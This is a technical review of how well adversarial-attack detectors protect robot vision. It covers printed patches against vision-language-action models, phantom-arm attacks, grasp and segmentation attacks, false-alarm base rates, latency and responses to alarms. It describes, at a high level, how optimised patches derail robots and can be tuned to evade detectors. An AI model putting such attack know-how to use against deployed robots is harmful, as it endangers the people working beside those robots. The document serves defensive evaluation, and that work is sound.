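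The table compares SAEgis's average results over three attacks with those of two other methods. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall, since each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. All the thresholds had a target of 2%.

| Method | TPR, same dataset | FPR, same dataset | TPR, other dataset | FPR, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to average clean and attacked images | 98.6% | 2% | 99.9% | 47% |
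| Attention maps (PIP) | 92.4% | 2% | 70.4% | 2% |
| SAEgis | 97.0% | 2% | 96.2% | 8% |

On familiar data, the similarity method is slightly better than SAEgis. On a new dataset it is nearly useless, because it flags almost half of all clean images. PIP raises no more false alarms than before but misses many more attacks. SAEgis holds up best, although its false-positive rate is still about four times the target. Results also depend on the direction of the move. When SAEgis was moved from medical images to photographs, it flagged as many as 22 of the 100 clean pictures, while one of the moves in the other direction produced only one false alarm per test.

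These results come from a version of SAEgis that combines three layers of the model. The errors of a one-layer version are hard to predict. Researchers twice moved it from the same photographs to the same medical images, using different attacks to choose the features and test the detector. In one case it flagged about 41% of clean medical images. In the other it flagged only 1% but missed 34% of the attacks. Clean images from the new source would help set a better threshold, but they would not show how many attacks the detector then misses.

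## From benchmark images to a robot's camera: attacks and tasks

A detector that catches attacks on CIFAR-10 may not protect a robot, because both the attacks and the vision system's task tend to differ. The attacker often has to put something in front of the robot's camera instead of editing an image file. The vision system may output a label for every pixel, a place to grip or a movement of the arm, instead of one label for the whole image.

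### From faint noise to a printed patch

The standard attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value in a stored image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. To attack a robot this way, someone would have to alter each image between the camera and the neural network, and with that much access they could probably send commands to the motors instead.

An attacker can more easily leave a printed pattern on the table, stick it on an object or repaint the object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sets out typical rules for such an attack. The attacker may place one patch in the robot's view, limited in area but showing anything, and can't change the model, the robot's state or its instructions.

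Even a small patch can exceed both standard CIFAR budgets. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels that changes each of its 75 values by half the brightness range leaves almost 98% of the image unchanged. But the largest single change is about 16 times the L-infinity budget, and the L2 length of the whole change is 4.3, more than eight times the L2 budget. Detection rates and proofs that cover only perturbations within these budgets don't apply to this patch.

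A printed pattern also has to work from many viewpoints. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a 25-centimetre square to disrupt models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction directly into robot movements, many of which are vision-language-action (VLA) models. In each round, they take one moment from each of ten simulated tasks, rotate the patch and vary its brightness and contrast. They compute how it would look to a fixed camera and to a camera on the robot's wrist, allowing for objects that hide parts of it. Then they adjust its colours to change the model's internal features as much as possible. The result is one patch for all tasks and both cameras.

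### Why a detector of faint noise may miss a patch

Feature squeezing relies on smoothing to destroy an attack's finely tuned noise. A patch with large areas of strong colour changes little when smoothed, so the network may make the same wrong prediction before and after. A reconstruction detector can miss a patch even when its autoencoder rebuilds the patch badly. If the detector averages the error over the whole picture, the large unchanged area brings the average down.

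A patch also gives a detector more to find because it is visible. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tests several detectors on two VLA models, OpenVLA and π0, in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm carries out household tasks. Each test used 280 clean and 280 attacked camera images. The table gives the AUC averaged over four groups of tasks. Deep kNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, LGS looks for regions with unusually sharp changes in brightness, and VPC is the detector the paper introduces.

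| Model and attack | Feature squeezing | Deep kNN | LGS | VPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack patch | 93.2% | 99.0% | 93.1% | 99.2% |
| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS patch | 92.3% | 97.9% | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA patch | 92.1% | 99.4% | 44.5% | 99.5% |
| OpenVLA, phantom arm | 53.3% | 78.1% | 50.2% | 97.4% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack patch | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS patch | 56.6% | 99.8% | 76.5% | 98.6% |
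| π0, EDPA patch | 71.1% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| π0, phantom arm | 62.1% | 71.3% | 54.3% | 95.0% |

Feature squeezing did better against patches than the argument above suggests, at least on OpenVLA. Its low scores on π0 may be partly because some patches did little harm there. The UPA-RFAS and EDPA patches transferred poorly to π0, and on one group of tasks the robot succeeded as often with either patch as without it. If a patch barely affects the robot's actions, simplifying the image has little effect to remove. The VLA-Hijack patch seriously harmed π0's performance, and feature squeezing detected it almost perfectly.

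The phantom arm attack is a more serious problem. It adds a second, natural-looking robot arm to the picture, and it cut OpenVLA's success rate from between 53% and 78% to 7% or less. Feature squeezing and LGS performed close to chance because the picture contains no noise or strange texture. Natural-looking patches, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* produces with an image generator, could also evade detectors that look for strange textures.

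None of these attacks was designed to evade feature squeezing, Deep kNN or LGS. An attack aimed at these detectors would probably lower their scores, as it did on CIFAR-10.

### Light, angle and repeated views

Attacks are also harder to carry out in the physical world. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a test with a printed patch and 540 frames from a phone camera. In brighter light, the patch was less effective and the defences worked better. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, with detection scores 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles.

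The same test shows how much a defence's ranking can depend on the setting. LGS removed the printed patch effectively, but it did no better than guessing on some of the robot patches above. Another defence, PAD, did well on digital images but worse than many others on the printed patch, because it tended to mistake people for patches. This error could make a robot more dangerous than one without a defence, because it would erase people from the robot's view.

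Tests on cars provide the best evidence that published attack rates can overstate the danger. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four recent car models on sale in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks and prepared each on two surrogate models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives.

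Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. However, the test conditions were narrow, since the researchers drove at 5 miles an hour on a parking roof on sunny afternoons.

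Three of the four cars store the signs they detect, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it, the cars still had it stored a minute later and deleted it only when they drove past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has a 90% chance of working at each, independently of the others, it succeeds only 35% of the time. Storing signs also makes it easier to fool the car with a fake one. If the car has only a 10% chance of accepting a fake sign at each of ten independent moments, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time. Real moments aren't independent, since a patch that works from one position will often work from the next, but this doesn't reverse either effect.

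Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated some published results on this basis, and attack success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less. But memory of stop signs can't explain all the failed attacks in their own tests, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks defeated had it. Many of the patches probably didn't transfer from the surrogate to the car's own model.

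Repeated views can help a detector in the same way, because it needs to catch the patch in only one of many frames. However, a patch that evades the detector in one frame may also evade it from similar viewpoints.

### Attacks on robots since 2017

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) was an early study of detection for robots. It used the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that learns to recognise objects people show it, and pictures of 28 objects from the robot's camera. A ready-made network turned each picture into 4,096 features, and a simple classifier for each object then gave a score. The defence was a reject option, in which the robot would ask a person instead of naming an object if no score was above zero.

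The reject option made attacks considerably harder. The system did better on very slightly altered pictures than on clean ones, probably because the altered pictures landed far from all training examples and it rejected them. Larger changes pushed the features into a region full of genuine examples of another object, where a rule based on the features can't distinguish the altered pictures from the genuine ones. A stricter threshold helped, but it also rejected more clean pictures.

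Melis and colleagues traced the weakness to the network that computes the features. Random changes of a fixed size moved the features by 0.022 on average, while attacks of the same size moved them by 2.386, about 108 times as far. A new rule at the end of the system can't repair this weakness in the network. The attacks were made by changing stored files. In one example, they altered only the label on a detergent bottle to imitate a sticker, but they never printed the sticker.

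Attacks on VLA models have since moved from files to real objects. According to *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one of the first patch attacks on these models made every task fail in some simulated tests and succeeded in more than 43% of real-world trials. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a patch that made a real robot fail in every run, although the attacker had no access to the robot's model. It also explains that attacks are harder on a real robot because the controller smooths the arm's path and the mechanics can absorb some wrong decisions.

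The attacker doesn't need to see the whole task either. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from only the beginning of a run, and it still greatly reduced task success in simulation and on a real robot.

Results disagree about how much the patch's position matters. *When Robots Obey the Patch* found that it made no difference, but only in three trials. Liu and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials for each model and position and found a large effect:

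| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch at the table's lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 85.8% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 90.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 82.5% |

The figures are task success rates. The attacker knew only FastWAM's weights, so the other rows show how well the patch transfers. Moving the patch away from the object the robot has to handle removes most of its effect. For a detector, this means the same patch can be dangerous in one place and nearly harmless in another. Liu and colleagues also report that printed copies of their patches disrupted a real robot's tasks.

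The random patches make it harder to decide what a detector should flag. They contain no optimised pattern, yet they cut FastWAM's success rate by a third, so an operator would want a warning about them. But Wang, Xu and Li count pictures with random-noise patches as harmless and set their threshold so that the detector flags fewer than 5% of them.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) argues that a lack of patch datasets has significantly limited the development of defences. No patch dataset serves as a standard benchmark the way CIFAR-10 does for faint noise.

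### When the output is a label for every pixel

A CIFAR-10 image has only one label, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "person", so an attack can succeed in one part of the image and fail in another.

Researchers usually measure segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the reference assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as "person", 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60/140, or 43%. The mean IoU averages this over all classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. This matters for safety because missing a 100-pixel pedestrian in a 224-by-224-pixel image lowers the share of correct pixels by only 0.2 percentage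 points.

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, report how FGSM affects a segmentation network:

| FGSM budget | Correct pixels | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 78% | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 65% | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 49% | 0.10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budgets of 0.02 and 0.10 are about 5/255 and 26/255. The mean IoU falls faster than the share of correct pixels, which suggests that accuracy drops most on classes that cover fewer pixels. The perfect score without an attack is suspicious, since no segmentation network matches human labels exactly on real street scenes. The reference was probably the network's own output on the clean image, in which case the table shows how much the output changed rather than how often it was wrong.

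These figures show that the network needs protection, but they don't measure how well the detector works. Sharawy and colleagues built the detector from an image classifier with a new last layer of 102 classes. They kept only the weights of the first two classes and used these as the outputs for "clean" and "attacked". It isn't clear why the first two classes should have that meaning.

The validation results also raise doubt because they often match those of a detector that flags every image or none. In seven of the first ten training rounds for the smaller network and eight of ten for the larger, the accuracy is 0.7, the precision 0.7, the recall 0.5 and the F1 score 0.8. If two thirds of the images belonged to one class, a detector that always chose that class would have 67% accuracy and precision, 50% average recall over the two classes, and an F1 score of 80% for the larger class. The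 smaller network reaches a perfect score in the other three rounds, but jumps between 0.7 and 1.0 suggest a very small validation set.

Sharawy and colleagues report no false-positive rate. They cite Carlini and Wagner and acknowledge that many detectors fail against attackers who know about them, but they do not test their own detector against such an attacker. Their experiments use neither patches nor a robot. The paper therefore provides no evidence that its detector would protect a robot, despite its title.

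### When the output is a grasp

A grasping network gives each position in the image a quality score, and the robot grips where the score is highest. Suppose the best position is on a cup, with a score of 0.80, and a position on a person's hand scores 0.78. An attack that adds 0.03 to the hand's score moves the gripper to the hand. An attack that raises the score of a corner of the table from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the output ten times as much, but the robot still grips the cup. A detector that measures the total change in the output would rank the harmless attack above the dangerous one.

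The network can also give the hand the highest score without any attacker. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) use attack methods to address this danger in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*. Their software finds the hand in each camera frame, inserts an optimised patch there and adjusts it in a few steps, so that the network's scores steer the gripper away from the hand. They tested the method on standard datasets and on a robot built to work beside people.

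The work on safe grasping and the detector by Sharawy and colleagues both aim to make robot vision safer, but they would conflict. A detector trained to flag any optimised pattern, and placed after the patch is inserted, would raise an alarm whenever the safety measure was working. Whether such a pattern is an attack depends on who put it there and what the robot then does, which the pixels alone don't show.

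The grasping network also uses a depth image, which records how far away each point is. Xie and colleagues write that such networks react more strongly to depth than to colour. A flat sheet of paper hardly changes the depth image, so an attacker with only a printer may have less influence over these robots than over robots that use only colour.

### When the output is a movement

VLA models output numbers for the arm's next movements, and there is usually no single right answer. Moving the gripper 3.0 or 3.1 centimetres may make no difference. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so a small error can grow. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that errors in perception pass into planning and control with little human oversight, and that static benchmarks rarely capture the consequences.

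*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether movements are similar enough, rather than whether labels are the same. The method covers part of the picture with a square mask and computes the movement. It then adds a second mask at each possible position in turn and checks whether the movement stays similar, allowing for how much each pair of masks normally changes the movement on clean pictures. If the movement passes every check, the robot carries it out with a certificate. Provided the patch isn't too large, at least one second mask must have covered it completely, so the movement is close to one that the patch couldn't have influenced.

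The certificate covers patches of any design, including those that target the defence. But it guarantees only a consistent movement, so the robot may still fail at the task. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold so that up to half of clean runs may contain a movement that fails the checks. If the method were used as an alarm, it could therefore interrupt up to half of runs even without an attack.

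The method did worse on a real robot than in simulation. The robot completed 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with one, and 6 of 10 with a patch and the defence. Only 3 of these 6 successes had a certificate throughout. With ten trials per condition, the improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal features of a VLA model. When a patch appeared ten times during each simulated run, the detector caught 84.9% of its appearances at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, which would be excellent on CIFAR-10. After each alarm, the system weakened an internal feature linked to the patch. Task success rose only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without a patch.

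Better detection would not have helped much. When Horiba and colleagues told the system exactly when the patch was present, the success rate was 29.2%, no better within the margin of error. The weak point was how the system responded after the patch was detected. A CIFAR-10 test can't reveal this because it ends once the detector has flagged the image.

A stronger response can restore more of the robot's task success. Zhu and colleagues use the model's own attention to locate suspicious regions, try several ways of blurring or covering them, and keep the one that most reduces the model's attention to those regions. In simulation, this raised task success under one attack from 0% to 52.9%, though each decision took about half a second.

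### Comparing the picture with the robot's joints

VPC, the detector by Wang, Xu and Li, uses information that a CIFAR-10 detector never has. Sensors in the joints tell the robot where its arm is, and a printed patch can't change their readings. The detector works in three steps:

1. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, it computes which squares of the picture should show the robot.
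2. It compares the model's features in each square with typical features of the robot and of the background, using the Mahalanobis distance. This gives each square a share π of the evidence for where the model "sees" the robot.
3. It measures how far this evidence lies from where the arm should be.

The suspicion score is

D = √( Σ πₖ · dₖ² )

where dₖ is the distance from square k to the nearest square that should show the robot. If all the evidence lies on the arm, D is 0. If a tenth of it lies on a patch five squares away, D is √(0.1 × 25), or about 1.6 squares.

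In simulation, the detector flagged 97.8% of attacked pictures on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false-positive rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. A real robot arm was then given the task of picking up a yellow duck and putting it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, which also hides suspicious regions from the model, the detector flagged all 20 attacked trials and the robot completed 16. With only 20 trials, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%.

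Wang, Xu and Li also tested a patch designed to keep the detector's suspicion score low. Patches that evaded the detector did little more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging, but the attack added the suspicion score to its main goal with a fixed weight, a method that Bryniarski and colleagues found can fail even against weak detectors. The test also covered only one model and one group of tasks, in simulation.

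The detector's design leaves a gap, because a patch that makes the robot misjudge an object without disturbing its view of its own arm should get a low score. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this and argue that such attacks need more knowledge of the task. The patch by Liu and colleagues casts some doubt on that argument, because the same pattern disrupted the robot's handling of whichever object it lay under, across many tasks. When they moved it under the second of two objects, the robot had usually handled the first correctly before it failed. Wang, Xu and Li did not test their detector on this patch, which may or may not disturb the robot's view of its arm.

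### What a test on a robot has to report

A convincing test needs the real robot and camera, and an object that an attacker could make, seen at the distances, angles and light levels of normal work. Researchers should report how many attacked runs the detector flags before the robot does something harmful, and how many clean runs it flags at the same threshold. At least one of the printed attacks should target the detector. Researchers should also report task success with and without the attack, each with the detector on and off, because false alarms can also ruin a run.

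| Study | Physical attack on a real robot | Detection rate | False alarms | Detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | No | Only as part of accuracy | Only as part of accuracy | Not separately |
| Sharawy and colleagues | No | Not given | Not given | No |
| Horiba and colleagues | No | 82% to 85%, simulation | 0.4% to 0.7%, simulation | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, 10 trials | Certificates instead | Up to 50% of clean runs allowed | Covered by proof, for patches up to a set size |
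| Wang, Xu and Li | Yes, 20 trials | 20 of 20 trials | 0.9% to 1.7%, simulation | Simulation only |

None of these detectors has passed the full test. The one by Wang, Xu and Li comes closest. Two more experiments on the same arm would fill the largest gaps: a long series of clean runs with the detector on, and a test against a printed patch designed to evade it.

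## False alarms and response times on a running robot

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, in under six minutes. A detector that checks every frame raises 90 false alarms a minute at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, and 18 at 1%. In many benchmark tests half of the images are attacked, but a robot may work for weeks without encountering an attack.

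Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows an attack and the detector catches 90% of those frames:

| FPR | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 18 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 47% |

In the top row, 10 of the 100,000 frames are attacked. The detector catches nine of them and also flags about 5,000 clean frames. The lower rows are optimistic because they leave out the extra attacks that a stricter threshold normally misses.

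For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's FPR is that low, a researcher would need to test it on about 33,000 independent clean images without a false alarm, more than three times the number in the CIFAR-10 test set.

This problem is also known in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, which argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate to be effective. The review finds that researchers still have no clear idea how low. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect in detectors for software agents that run on language models. One detector had a respectable AUC of 87.9%, but when 2% of the runs were attacks, it gave about 12 false alerts for every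 true one.

An attack on a robot would probably span many consecutive frames, since a printed patch stays in view for a while. One attacked frame in 10,000 could mean a single 30-second attack in 83 hours of operation. A detector with a 90% detection rate would almost certainly notice such an attack, but by then it would have raised about 450,000 false alarms.

When attacks are this rare, a detector can lower the accuracy of the whole system. Yun and colleagues calculate overall accuracy as

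(1 − p) × accuracy on clean images + p × accuracy on attacked images

where p is the share of images under attack, and a flag counts as an error on a clean image but as a success on an attacked one. Their CIFAR-10 classifier alone scores 92.49% on clean images and 25.75% under FGSM. With the detector at 1% FPR, the figures are 91.77% and 71.43%. The detector therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of images are attacked. At 5% FPR, the break-even point is 5.7%.

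This measure treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, which few robot owners would accept. When one image in 10,000 is attacked, the detector at 1% FPR is worth using if a missed attack is at least 160 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems plausible for a robot arm working next to a person but doubtful for one that sorts parcels.

### Several alarms in a row

To avoid reacting to false alarms, the robot could wait for several consecutive alarms. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row at 5% FPR is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the probability of five in a row is about 1 in 3 million. The robot would lose little protection against a patch that stays in view, because a detector that catches 90% of attacked frames would almost certainly produce five alarms in a row within a second.

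However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A wrist camera moving at 10 centimetres a second travels about 3 millimetres between frames. If the reflection on a kettle gives one frame a high suspicion score, the next frame will probably get one too. The table shows how this affects interruptions, counting each unbroken run of alarms as one. The 90% in the last column is assumed for illustration.

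| Alarms needed in a row | Errors independent | Each false alarm followed by another 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 interruptions a minute | 9 a minute |
| 3 | One every 4.7 minutes | 7.3 a minute |
| 5 | One every 31 hours | 5.9 a minute |

Both columns have the same FPR of 5%, so we can't distinguish them using a benchmark of separate photographs. A recording of the robot's ordinary work without attacks would show which column is closer to the truth. If errors cluster, the robot could compare frames taken further apart or from a second camera, but it would react more slowly.

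The rule also works badly for a detector that misses most attacked frames. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far flagged 38.8% of CIFAR-10 images from an attack designed to evade it. At that rate, even if its errors are independent, the chance of five alarms in a row within one second is about 14%.

*USAD* avoids single-frame alarms by testing a whole window of images at once against a clean reference set. With windows of 50 frames and a false-alarm rate of 5% per window, a robot would get 1.8 false alarms a minute, compared with 90 if each frame were tested separately at the same rate. But detection falls as the attacked share of the window shrinks. On CIFAR-10, *USAD* detected 65% of windows in which 10% of the images were attacked, and 15% when the share was 5%. At 2%, it flagged no more windows than it would by chance. When the attacked share halves, *USAD* needs roughly four times as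 many images for the same reliability.

*USAD* sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the reference images together with the new ones. This is valid only if clean images from the two groups are interchangeable, and 50 consecutive video frames are not interchangeable with 100 varied photographs. One of the two quantities *USAD* measures is the spread of the images' features, which will be very small for frames of the same table. A clean video could therefore set off the alarm just because its frames are alike.

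The paper's own video test avoids most of this difficulty because it compared attacked frames with clean frames from the same class. A robot entering an unfamiliar room has no matching clean frames. The test used 40-frame clips from 65 videos of people applying eye make-up or practising archery, and *USAD* detected 81.5% of the attacks without a false alarm.

### Noise, compression and unfamiliar objects

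A robot's camera also produces clean images that look unlike the test set. Besides pixelation, Yun and colleagues tested four other harmless changes to clean CIFAR-10 images, with the threshold set for 5% FPR on unaltered ones:

| Change to clean images | FPR at the old threshold | False alarms per minute at 30 frames a second | FPR at a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 84 | 4.5% |
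| Brightness | 5.2% | 94 | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 116 | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 630 | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 1,418 | 4.9% |

Although brightness has only a small effect, the detector might still work poorly in a dark room. In poor light, a camera amplifies its signal, which adds noise, or exposes each frame for longer, which adds blur when the robot moves.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In a separate test, random noise of up to 32/255 raised the FPR from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.4% at a stricter one. Noise of up to 8/255 barely changed either rate.

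Setting a new threshold for each condition restores the FPR, but a threshold raised enough to pass most pixelated images also lets through at least as many attacked images as before, and usually more. The robot would also need to know which condition it is in. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues found that calibrating on only one kind of harmless change left too many false alarms on others, while calibrating on a mixture of cropped, mirrored and noisy images gave close to the intended rate for all three. Calibrating on a mixture of images from the robot's workplace would be a sensible starting point.

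Video compression may cause more false alarms than noise, because it also leaves fine, regular patterns in an image. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applied harmless changes to 20 real images and measured how closely the results resembled attacks in the features its detector uses. Images saved again as JPEGs had a similarity above 0.92, too close to tell apart from attacks. Stronger noise and blur stayed below 0.70, though weak noise reached 0.89. Real photographs with heavy JPEG compression set off a false alarm almost every time. The detector protects systems that look for fake faces, so these figures may not apply to robots, but many robots compress their video before sending it to another computer.

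Small natural differences matter less. *USAD* tested its detector on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. The detector's two parts flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean windows instead of 5%. With the thresholds raised so that only 1% of these windows set off an alarm, both parts still caught more than 99% of windows full of PGD images. Windows in which every image was attacked were therefore much easier to distinguish than the change of photographs.

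New kinds of object are harder to handle, because an alarm about one may be useful. *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) uses a single measure for attacks and unknown classes. The system compares each image with typical examples of the known classes. If the similarity is unusually low, a denoising network cleans the image and the system compares it again. If the similarity recovers, the system reports an attack and gives the cleaned image's label. Otherwise, it reports a new class and stores the image as an example of it.

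The researchers trained the system on nine CIFAR-10 classes and then showed it trucks. It recognised 62.3% of them as new with one feature extractor and 83.4% with a better one. Trucks are a difficult test because automobiles were among the known classes, but a robot would still have given many of them a familiar label. Adding the defence also reduced accuracy on clean images of known classes, from 92.0% to 80.9% and from 97.6% to 92.9%. Those figures don't show how much of the loss came from false alarms.

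*UNICAD* relies entirely on its denoiser to distinguish attacks from new objects. If the denoiser fails to remove an attack, the system will treat it as a new class and add it to its memory, where later attacks of the same kind may match it. The reported tests used standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD, but an attacker who knew about the denoiser could try to cause this failure deliberately.

### Detectors that look for repeated queries

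Some detectors examine the history of requests to a classifier to catch query-only attacks such as Square and HopSkipJump, which submit thousands of almost identical images. Blacklight, for example, stores short fingerprints of small parts of each image and raises an alarm when a new image shares too many fingerprints with earlier ones.

Ordinary video has the same property. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave detectors 100 sequences of 50 images from each of several sources. The table shows how many they flagged:

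| Sequence | Blacklight, default: CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned: CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | New detector: CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with varying noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every sequence of harmless camera stills. Tuning removed those false alarms, but Blacklight then missed about half of the attacks.

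Lee and colleagues add a second check, which runs once their detector has found at least 15 similar images. It uses the probability that the classifier gives to the first image's label. During an attack, this probability tends to drift because each query builds on the results of earlier ones. On harmless stills, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern. In this experiment, a statistical test for correlation over time separated the two cases perfectly.

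The assumption is reasonable for the surveillance camera in their example, but less so for a moving robot. As a robot approaches a mug, the probability of "mug" may rise steadily from 40% to 95%, and it will fall again as the gripper covers the mug. Either change is a correlation over time, and the test cannot identify the robot's own movement as the cause. In another experiment, the researchers mixed attacks with camera stills but shuffled the harmless images, which would have removed any such trend. The method needs a test on video from a moving camera before anyone uses it on a robot.

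These detectors also address a narrow threat. Someone who prepares a patch on a surrogate model and tapes it to a table never sends a series of queries to the robot's classifier. Query detectors make more sense on a server that classifies images for many customers. A robot's video would be part of the normal traffic there, and a false alarm could cut off the robot's vision service, since Lee and colleagues suggest banning accounts that send attack queries.

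### How long an alarm takes

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far takes 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 milliseconds per 96-by-96-pixel image. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels above that size, a 224-by-224-pixel image would take about 8 milliseconds, which would leave time for the robot's other calculations. However, a robot's onboard computer may be much slower than the researchers' machine, and times per image are often measured by processing many images together.

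In runs of about 30,000 queries without a graphics processor, the detector by Lee and colleagues averaged about 2 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. That is fast enough for video, but the detector needed an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to recognise an attack. At 30 frames a second, collecting 20 images takes about 0.7 seconds and collecting 45 takes 1.5 seconds.

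*USAD* took a third of a second to collect a window of ten images, and the slower of its two statistics took another 0.64 seconds to compute. A robot moving at one metre a second would travel about a metre between the first attacked frame and the alarm. Taking half as many noisy samples of each image cut the computing time to 0.37 seconds without reducing detection. Taking a quarter of the original number cut it to 0.24 seconds, but the detection rate fell from 50% to 35%.

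A robot can wait for the detector's answer before it moves, or it can move first and correct itself later. Waiting delays every movement, including those on clean images, while moving first means acting on unchecked images. The choice hardly matters with the fast verifier, but waiting for *USAD* would limit the robot to about one decision a second. In their survey of autonomous systems, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues therefore include real-time capability among their four criteria for scoring defences, alongside adaptability, interpretability and efficient use of resources.

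### What the robot does next

A robot can stop after an alarm. With independent errors at 5% FPR, it would work for an average of two thirds of a second before the next false alarm. If every alarm caused a two-second pause, the robot would stand still three quarters of the time. At 1% FPR, it would still stand still more than a third of the time. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car is in fast traffic or an arm is holding something heavy above a person.

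Slowing down is less disruptive and gives the detector more frames before the robot reaches anything. If the robot normally moves at one metre per second, halving its speed cuts its travel during a one-second delay to half a metre. The robot could also briefly rely on a sensor that the attack doesn't affect, such as a depth camera or the sensors in its joints. It can keep working this way if the other sensor gives enough information for the task, as depth does for avoiding a table but not for reading a label.

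*USAD* suggests slowing the source of suspicious images, starting defences that need more computation, or sending the images to a person. Human review works only if alarms are rare. In the example at 5% FPR, about one alarm in 560 would be real, and an operator who had already dismissed 500 would probably dismiss the next one too, even if it were real.

Running checks less often would help more than hiring more operators. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-stakes decisions, such as a large bank transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and a false alarm is easier to justify. A robot arm could run its strictest check just before closing the gripper. At two grips a minute and an FPR of 5%, this would cause one false alarm every ten minutes on average. The arm would still need some protection between grips, because a patch can also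 misdirect its path.

Any automatic response also gives an attacker a new target. An attacker can stop the robot just by setting off the detector, whereas making it do something harmful requires fooling the vision system and getting past the detector. A conspicuous printed pattern on a wall might set off the detector, even if it would not otherwise affect the robot's movements. Requiring five alarms in a row would not help, because the pattern stays where it is. This attack would work more reliably against detectors that are better at finding patches.

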